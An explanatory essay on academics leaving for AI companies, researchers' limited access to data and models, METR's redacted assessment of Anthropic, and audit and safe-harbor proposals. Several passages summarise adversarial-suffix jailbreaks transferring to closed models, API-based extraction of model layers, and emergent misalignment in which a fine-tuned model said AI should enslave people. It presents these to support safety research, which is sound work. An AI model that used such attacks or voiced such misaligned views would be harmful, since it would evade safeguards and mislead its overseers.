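Academics who can't get enough computing power at a university can often get it by joining a company. Their colleagues worry that they will then publish less, and that findings anyone could have read and checked will become company property. Two studies from 2026 looked for evidence of this in the careers of many thousands of researchers.

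Most earlier studies traced researchers through their papers, so anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing disappeared from the data. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, avoided this by linking papers to employment records held by the US Census Bureau. They followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period.

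Akcigit and colleagues counted every employer other than a college or university as industry. The 68% therefore includes people who worked for hospitals and other organisations that don't sell AI, and older researchers who left universities often went into health care. The trend is clear, but the figure overstates how many worked for AI companies.

### Pay

In 2001, an AI researcher in industry had to earn about $595,000 a year to be among the best-paid 1%. By 2021, the threshold was $1.94 million (both figures are in 2015 dollars). In universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options, so they probably understate the gap.

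The pay gap is much smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in universities. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation over the two decades, but this is not good evidence that professors' pay fell. Akcigit and colleagues thought the average probably fell because the data included more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

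The largest offers have grown since then. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. That is $62.5 million a year, more than 100 times the pay that put an academic in the top 1% in 2021. Companies can also offer attention from famous people. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that when Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, was trying to recruit a promising student, Google arranged for the student to talk to its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive Sundar Pichai.

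AI researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who changed universities. For scientists in all fields the difference was 23%, close to the pay biologists gave up for more freedom in the study that Aghion and colleagues discussed. The much larger difference in AI is further evidence that companies are paying for scarce skills as well as compensating researchers for lost freedom.

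### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues used job moves between 2004 and 2018 to compare what academics produced after joining industry with what academics of the same age and field produced after changing universities. Both groups were willing to move, so they were probably more alike than people who left and people who stayed. Their output had also followed similar trends before the move.

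Three years later, the researchers in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year and had 530% more patents than the comparison predicted. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year.

Most academics have very few patents to begin with, so the larger percentage change in patents doesn't mean that patents more than replaced the lost papers. Suppose a researcher would have written four papers a year at a university and obtained one patent every ten years. After moving to a company, the same person would write 1.4 papers a year and obtain 0.63 patents, so the public would get 2.6 fewer papers and about half a patent more each year. A patent describes an invention publicly, but it lets the owner stop other people from using it.

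Some of these researchers might have published less anyway, since people who are tired of writing papers have a good reason to prefer a company job. The comparison can't fully rule this out, but a 65% fall would be hard to explain by a change in taste alone, especially as the two groups looked so similar beforehand.

### How a published paper leads to a company job

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 people who had published at any of 89 computer science conferences, using job histories from online professional profiles. They focused on moves to six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Among people who finished a doctorate in 2005, 5% worked for one of these firms three years later and 26% had a tenure-track job. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were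 11% and 15%.

People with more AI papers were more likely to join a top firm. This could be because the firms look for published authors, or because students who already want to work there choose to write AI papers. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes both accepted and rejected submissions, with reviewers' scores. They examined about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

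Accepted authors had written better papers and were more likely to have worked for a top firm already, so comparing them directly with rejected authors would be misleading. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore left out anyone who was at a top firm the year before. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, age, education, earlier publications and past jobs, and compared how the two groups' employment changed after the decision.

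This supports a causal claim because acceptance is partly a matter of luck. The conference's editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 out of 10 and rejected most of those below 5, but papers in between could be accepted or rejected. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, 60% of the accepted papers were rejected when a different editor handled them. If two authors have similar careers and scores but only one has a paper accepted, a later difference in their jobs is probably due to the acceptance. The match was imperfect because the rejected authors' average scores were still 0.38 points lower after weighting, and the editors may have noticed real differences in quality.

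Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of working for a top firm by about three percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The effect reached 9.4 points after three years for students and postdoctoral researchers, but was about two points for people in other academic jobs. Authors with accepted papers were no more likely to list a full-time job of any kind, so they had probably not just updated their profiles sooner.

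Companies therefore find many of their recruits early, through papers that anyone can read. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, though, only men became more likely to join a top firm in the long run. Women with an accepted paper were more likely to get a tenure-track job, although the estimates for women are less certain because there were fewer of them.

### Over a thousand missing papers

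To study what researchers publish after they move, Miserocchi and colleagues separately compared those whose first recorded move was to a top firm with those whose first move was to a tenure-track job. After five years, the researchers at top firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers than the tenure-track group's experience predicted, and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. A rough calculation from these results gave about 1,050 missing AI papers a year and 1,978 missing papers in other areas.

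Miserocchi and colleagues warned that the true fall in publications could be larger or smaller than their estimate. Researchers who hope to join a top firm may publish unusually often beforehand to attract an offer, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. But if their output was already growing faster than other people's, they might have written even more papers at a university than the estimate assumes. Before the move, the future company researchers had been publishing almost twice as often as the comparison group in the main areas of AI.

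The estimate also leaves out the papers written by whoever takes the academic job instead. Universities have a limited number of tenure-track jobs, and when one candidate goes to Google, another usually gets the job. The net loss is therefore probably smaller than 1,050, unless the second candidate is much less productive.

Even the full 1,050 papers would be less than 2% of the 2024 AI conference papers that Stanford HAI counted. But Miserocchi and colleagues counted only papers at the conferences used to rank computer science departments, where the loss would be much more noticeable. The 2021 NeurIPS meeting, for example, had just over twice that many papers.

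Within AI, the losses were largest in core AI and computer vision and smallest in language research. Outside AI, security, robotics, databases and human-computer interaction had some of the largest falls. Security and robotics researchers often look for ways a system can fail, so Miserocchi and colleagues worried that fewer of them would be free to check companies' products independently. Losing a few dozen security and robotics papers could matter more for safety than losing several hundred on recognising objects in photographs.

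### Whether fewer papers mean less knowledge

After joining a top firm, researchers became about ten percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years, but more likely to write AI papers in the most-cited tenth. Miserocchi and colleagues calculated the second result only for work with at least one citation, so it may partly reflect companies releasing only their strongest papers. Either way, the public seems to lose more ordinary AI papers than influential ones. But ordinary papers include replications and reports of failed methods, which other researchers need in order to judge what to trust.

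Company researchers also share knowledge in ways that neither study would count. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) noted that he announced it in a tweet instead of a preprint. A tweet was enough because other mathematicians could check the counterexample themselves. They could not check a claim about how a company's model behaved during training, which is much closer to what people studying AI risk need to know.

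Neither study covers the latest departures, either. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, and Miserocchi and colleagues' data end in 2023. The six top firms also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, so a researcher who joins it now may publish even less than earlier recruits did.

### The departures of 2026

Several well-known computer scientists left universities for companies in 2026. According to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. By this account, the main attraction was computing power.

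Tsimerman, a mathematician, moved to OpenAI the same month, though his reasons had more to do with safety. Companies were also hiring economists who study how AI affects jobs. Tiku reported that since May, Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had joined Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had joined Anthropic.

At least five of these eight academics took leave rather than resigning: Jain, Tsimerman, Imas, Jones and Korinek. It was unclear in July whether Koyejo would keep teaching. There is no complete list of departures, but 爱范儿 cited a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at just four leading AI companies.

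Computer science departments may publish fewer open models as well as fewer papers. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on training small open models. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warned that losing people to companies with closed models would make it harder for the West to compete with China's open models.

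When the economists join companies, the greater loss may be independent advice. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that few experts both understand the technology deeply and have the public's trust. If those who join companies can't speak freely, governments will have fewer people to ask just as they are deciding what to do about jobs. This loss would not show up in counts of papers, because an economist at Anthropic could publish as much as before and still be unable to criticise the company to a congressional committee.

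### Academics who stay

Stephen Casper of Harvard vowed in a May 2026 social media post never to work for a Big Tech company. He told Tiku that companies can narrow academics' research agendas and policy recommendations simply by hiring, because people avoid ruling out a future job. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had at least some idea of working for Anthropic one day.

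This is one person's impression of his colleagues, but the ICLR results make it more believable. A student who gets the right paper accepted has a better chance of joining a top firm, and so has a reason to choose topics that those firms value. Nobody has yet shown that students drop critical projects because of this. Economics could provide a test, because AI companies have only recently begun to hire many economists. If Casper is right, young economists in the specialities where these companies recruit should now become less willing to study questions that embarrass the companies, compared with economists in other specialities.

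Casper's vow gives readers a reason to trust his work, but a student would give up much more by making the same promise. Most doctoral students will never be offered a good academic job like his professorship at Harvard.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas made a broader case for staying in academia. They argue that as professors and students leave, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. They call the growing concentration of AI expertise in companies the "Silicon Tower". Friends and colleagues at their own universities have already left for those companies.

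Their argument applies best to people whose advice is useful because they are independent, such as a lawyer who helps a legislature write rules for AI. It is less persuasive for an engineer whose work requires a frontier model. Because company staff get new models first, academics who stay in academia to advise governments may be more trustworthy than company researchers but know less about the systems they are advising on.

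Universities have few ways to persuade academics to stay. Schneier on Security advised them to commit to work in the public interest and not to compete with technology companies on pay, even if the billionaires who back those companies offered to fund it. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, pointed to the freedom to work on a question for many years without having to produce commercial results. That freedom is worth much less to someone who would spend those years waiting for chips than to a mathematician who needs little equipment.

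### Academic standards inside companies

Academics who join companies may also change them. Kinder was confident that the economists at Google and Anthropic would push their employers to release more data, and Anthropic already publishes some data on how people use Claude. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, on leave from Duke University, argued that by publishing quickly his team helps policymakers act while they still have time. An outsider would have found it hard to do his team's research.

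*AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of the most sought-after researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies had challenged executives and influenced company policy. Many of these companies began as research laboratories that prized openness, and they can't build better models without such researchers. Any agreement the companies make with each other or with the government may therefore have to satisfy their leading scientists.

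Most researchers are too easy to replace to have this influence. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check how common this is.

A company may change its priorities even when its researchers have an outstanding record. DeepMind's AlphaFold is perhaps the best example of a company doing science that the public could use. But 爱范儿, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google had moved most of the original authors to other work within a year, and that almost a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, spent some time on an AI coding team before he left for Anthropic. Google replied that its science team had broadened its work, not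 changed direction. Either way, a university could not easily have moved a tenured professor from proteins to coding.

### Who comes back

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said that in the ideal cycle, academics would spend a few years in industry and then return to teach what they had learned there, according to 张. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said that if he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and return to working with poorly equipped students.

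The older data partly support him. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry five years later. They also found that 3.4% of academic AI researchers left each year by 2021, up from 2.2% about a decade earlier. At that rate, a university with 100 AI researchers would lose three or four a year and could expect about one of them to return. But these figures include many young researchers who had no university job waiting for them, so professors on leave may return more often.

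Universities could replace the academics who leave if enough new researchers took their places, but fewer now want to or can. In 2011, almost equal numbers of new AI PhD graduates went to industry and academia, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by 爱范儿. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia.

More academics are also working in both places at once. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true figures are probably higher because the records leave out most consulting. These researchers can bring experience back to their students every week, but they may be more careful about what they say about the company that pays them.

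Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jones would therefore normally have to choose between Stanford and Anthropic by about 2028. The business school's head of communications rejected the idea that such departures do harm and said that ties with industry complement the school's mission, but Soule said that she worried about losing professors to AI companies.

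## Whether academics get the data and model access they need

Academics with enough chips may still be unable to study the AI systems that concern them most. They may need the text a company used to train a model, records of how people use it, or access to the model itself. Companies hold most of this material and can refuse to share it, so more funding would not always help.

### Training data

Ordinary web text is easy to get. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been copying the public web for well over a decade and gives the copies away. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, cleaned part of this collection and released it as FineWeb, which contains about 15 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about as many tokens.

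Companies also buy text. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Companies can also take legal risks that would deter a university. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Academics are unlikely to be able to pay a settlement that large, and even free datasets can cause them legal trouble. The Pile, which a group of volunteers released in 2020, included nearly 200,000 pirated books, and its host removed the books after a complaint from a Danish group representing publishers.

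Academics are also losing access to some of the free web. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that website owners had restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, within a year. They had restricted at least 28% of the text from the most important and best-maintained sites. The owners mostly wanted to stop AI companies, but a general ban on automated copying also stops academics.

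Conversations with users are harder to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic train models on many of their consumers' chats unless the users opt out. A university researcher would normally need approval from an ethics committee to collect private conversations, and the committee would expect informed consent. For their WildChat dataset, the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them record and publish the conversations. They collected a million conversations, containing about 2.5 million exchanges. That is impressive for an academic project, but by mid-2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 million messages every minute and a half. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid the subjects that matter most for safety.

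Companies also pay people to judge models' answers, as RLHF requires. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. At an assumed $3 each, they would cost $4.2 million, far more than most research grants. Volunteers can do some of this work, and more than 13,000 helped write and rate the OpenAssistant dataset in 2023. Doctors or programmers who will volunteer to spend weeks marking difficult answers are much harder to find.

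Academics can answer some questions about training without a company's data. To find out whether a model solved a problem or memorized the answer, they need to search the text it was trained on. They can do this with the OLMo models because the Allen Institute publishes their training data. For this purpose, a weaker model with public data is more useful than a stronger one with secret data, but studying it cannot show whether a particular company's model memorized the answers to a safety test.

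### Records of real use

Companies usually release summaries of how people use their models, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic described its method for producing such summaries, Clio, in 2024. A model summarizes each conversation without identifying details and groups similar summaries. The system then discards groups drawn from too few people. Anthropic uses Clio for its regular reports on Claude's role in the economy and lets anyone download the figures.

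For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors classified messages automatically so that nobody had to read them. They found that about 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, and it is useful to anyone who assumes that chatbots mainly affect jobs.

Summaries are much less useful for studying harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. To find out whether ChatGPT made any of them better or worse, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

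Outside researchers would also need to check the classifier. If it wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of all its flags. OpenAI's classifier may be much better, but outsiders can't test it without labelled conversations. Summaries also tend to lose rare events, because a method that discards small groups to protect privacy may discard the first few people who use a model in a dangerous new way.

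Companies have a good reason not to publish people's conversations with chatbots. People tell chatbots much more than they tell search engines, and even searches can reveal who someone is. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

Confidential data can still support public research. The US Census Bureau, whose employment records Akcigit and colleagues used, lets approved researchers analyse them in secure facilities and checks the results before release. AI companies could make a similar arrangement for chat logs, preferably with people outside the company choosing the projects.

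Academics can also recruit their own participants. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also too short to show the effects of confiding in a chatbot for years.

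### From sending prompts to reading training records

Access to a model can mean anything from typing questions into a website to retraining the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguished three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, researchers see only what the model writes. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets them examine all the internals and train the model further. The table divides black-box access in two and adds training records, which Charnock and colleagues treated separately.

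| Access | What a researcher can do | A safety question it can answer | One it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Send prompts and read replies | Does the released system refuse this dangerous request? | What could the model do without the company's filters? |
| Special black-box access | Test an unfiltered version before release | Can testers get it to help with a cyberattack? | Does it have an ability that the testers failed to bring out? |
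| Grey-box access | See token probabilities or some internal activity | How likely is a particular harmful reply? | Would more training restore an ability the model seems to lack? |
| White-box access | Examine the internals and retrain the model | How easily can someone remove its safeguards? | Which step in the original training caused a fault? |
| Training records | Compare earlier versions, data and rewards | Did the model learn to hide its cheating during training? | How does it affect people who use it for years? |

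Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the researcher can calculate the reply's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wording the researcher has thought of, but it can reveal a danger that would affect thousands of people once millions were using the model.

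A 2025 discovery shows how different kinds of model access can contribute to the same research. Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in open-weight models.

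OpenAI's researchers later examined GPT-4o's internals and found patterns of activity that resembled a villainous character and helped explain the behaviour. Academics did similar work on small open-weight models. Outsiders could find the fault without seeing inside GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could explain it in that model.

Researchers also need time and information. Charnock and colleagues noted that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An academic who wants to design a new test, correct its errors and repeat it could easily need months. A company may also withdraw an old model before anyone has tried to reproduce results obtained with it.

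### Less disclosure

Companies disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The academics who run the index give a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. These cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (its abilities, limits and risks), and what happens after release. A company gets the point even if the practice it discloses is bad, so a high score is not a sign of safety.

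Stanford HAI reported that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, which are much the same things academics find hard to study.

The 18-point fall probably exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition added new questions, some of them about data and usage, and covered companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the strongest models.

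Of 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without training code. Other researchers can test what these models do but cannot repeat the training, and small decisions about how to mix the data or reward the model may never become public.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, far more access than academics normally get. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, a company may make rapid progress for months before anyone outside sees it in a product.

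According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about 15 interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted METR's description of the internal data, which included measurements from different stages of training, the compute each stage used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

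According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Almost no academic sees this kind of record. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive access to them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One combined measure of test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

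The public can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods rather than hardware), details of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts.

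From the test scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether progress has barely accelerated or nearly tripled. METR's judgement that the figure is near two rests partly on evidence that other experts cannot see. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. A second opinion would therefore be especially valuable, but another team would need the same access to give one.

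The access still produced information that the public would not otherwise have. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. Brinsa described a private version of the report, which METR also read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

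An evaluator that depends on a company for access can evidently still disagree with it in public. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

That dependence is a weakness, though. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and METR acknowledges receiving access and tokens from several leading companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

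Anthropic also decided what METR could examine. Partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company proposed to report publicly. Without an outside check, the public has to trust the company's own figures.

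On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

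Anthropic has offered METR better terms for its later work. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team, Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. It gave up any right to block publication and promised to redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. The new terms should help if Anthropic interprets the redaction categories narrowly, but they cover one chosen evaluator and give academics no right to similar access.

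### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The security risk is real, as attacks on METR earlier that year show. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key in March that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but attackers might succeed against a university department with worse security.

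Even modest access can reveal more than a company intended. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the probabilities available through OpenAI's API to recover an entire layer from each of two older OpenAI models, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Grey-box researchers need the same probabilities, so a sensible defence against theft can also hinder safety research.

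These concerns justify different restrictions. Privacy is a reason to let researchers analyse conversations in a secure facility instead of publishing the conversations, and security is a reason to vet researchers and record what they do. Charnock and colleagues suggested temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and software that lets researchers run tests on a model's internals without downloading its weights. All of this takes staff time, so companies could not offer it to every interested doctoral student.

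Competition is the hardest reason to assess, because the same redaction can protect both a company's profits and public safety. If Anthropic published a cheaper way to train powerful models, it would lose an advantage, and its rivals might build dangerous systems sooner. If it withheld the method, outsiders could not tell which concern mattered more. Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is persuasive. A parliamentary committee or regulator does not train models, so sharing evidence with it would speed up a rival's work only if someone leaked the material.

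### Permission to test

Many academics can't get special access, so they test the public product and may break the company's rules by doing so. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company may suspend the researcher's account.

In March 2024 more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report faults responsibly, or suspend their accounts. The academics behind the letter pointed out that several companies protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, but often not those who researched bias or harmful content.

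Progress since then has been patchy. Some companies have expanded programmes that pay outsiders to find ways around their safeguards, usually with legal protection within set limits. But in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption protecting AI researchers from a law against bypassing digital locks. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending safe harbors. These would cover only researchers and auditors who follow established practices, so that careless hackers would not be protected.

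A safe harbor is easy to offer and would help the many academics who work with public products by giving them less reason to fear losing their accounts. It would not expand their access beyond what the first row of the table describes.

### What European and British rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most powerful models, together with information and time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

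The word "appropriate" is difficult because under the Code it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each meaning. Best practice would be black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The state of the art would be grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. The more innovative standard would be white-box access with comprehensive information, which would suit a model whose release depends on the results.

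This is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind the companies, so a company could give evaluators a few days of black-box testing and argue that this was appropriate. The arrangement is also for evaluators who assess a company's risks, and an academic with an unusual idea may not qualify.

Britain guarantees less access by law, although its AI Security Institute is technically strong. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent checks on safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. The institute can test models before release because companies agree to it. Byrne's exchange with Anthropic, which began nine days after his committee published the report, illustrates what happens when they don't agree.

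### Audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing AI companies, just as companies' financial accounts are already audited. Auditors would confidentially examine a company's models, training, security and decisions, then publish a conclusion. The group included METR staff and academics such as Stephen Casper, though not everyone listed endorses every claim.

They described four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and assess the whole company instead of one model. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not technically possible yet.

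METR's work at Anthropic is a promising but incomplete example of this approach. METR interviewed staff and read internal records, as an auditor would. But Brundage and colleagues said auditors should also be able to examine compute allocation, and Anthropic withdrew that from METR's assessment. Brundage and colleagues also proposed that boards and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report even if the public gets a redacted one. Under such a rule, Byrne's request might not have been necessary.

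A company that pays its auditor may choose a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues wanted standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and a body to supervise auditors. They also called for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

Audits would help the public decide whether to believe a company more directly than they would help academics understand how AI works. An auditor who discovers why a model deceives its users may have to keep the explanation secret. Academics who become auditors would learn a good deal, but doctoral students cannot build careers on findings they cannot publish.

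### Open-weight models as substitutes

Academics who need white-box access can use open-weight models without asking anyone, and other researchers can repeat the work on exactly the same weights.

The strongest open-weight models are still only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024, and in 2025 it put the average at about three months on a combined index of test scores. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the strongest open-weight models qualify. These comparisons cover only released models, and company staff may already be working with something better. The lag in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, can also be longer than the average.

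For a study that will take a year, a delay of a few months matters less than whether a finding about one model holds for another. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used the internals of open-weight models to find strings of apparently meaningless text that made the models answer harmful requests. When they tried the same strings on closed models, the attack worked on 66% of test requests to Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The academics had found a serious weakness in products they could not inspect, but they could not have predicted from the open models which product would resist the attack better.

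Open weights also don't include the filters, monitoring and hidden instructions that a company's chatbot may have, and most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and records private. Nobody could have explained the 2026 hacking incidents by studying an open-weight model, for example, because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs.

The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, which can stop releasing them at any time. Governments may also restrict these models. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, and anyone can remove the safeguards, so the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as another gap in British regulation. Strict rules could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but unless the rules also gave researchers secure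 access, academics would lose the only strong models they can fully examine.

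## Whether profit changes which risks are studied and published

Access to data and models is useful only if researchers can ask awkward questions and publish the answers. Companies that sell AI have financial reasons to discourage both, and some academics think this explains why certain risks get so little attention.

### What the two sectors publish about safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five companies and six American universities published about generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

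The researchers collected 9,439 papers from a public database and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, then roughly halved the collection by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation". They used a small OpenAI model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts, which removed about two-thirds of the papers and left 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also used the model to sort these into eight categories, such as alignment, testing, ethics and bias, or the risks of products already in use. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to each one's share of the authors.

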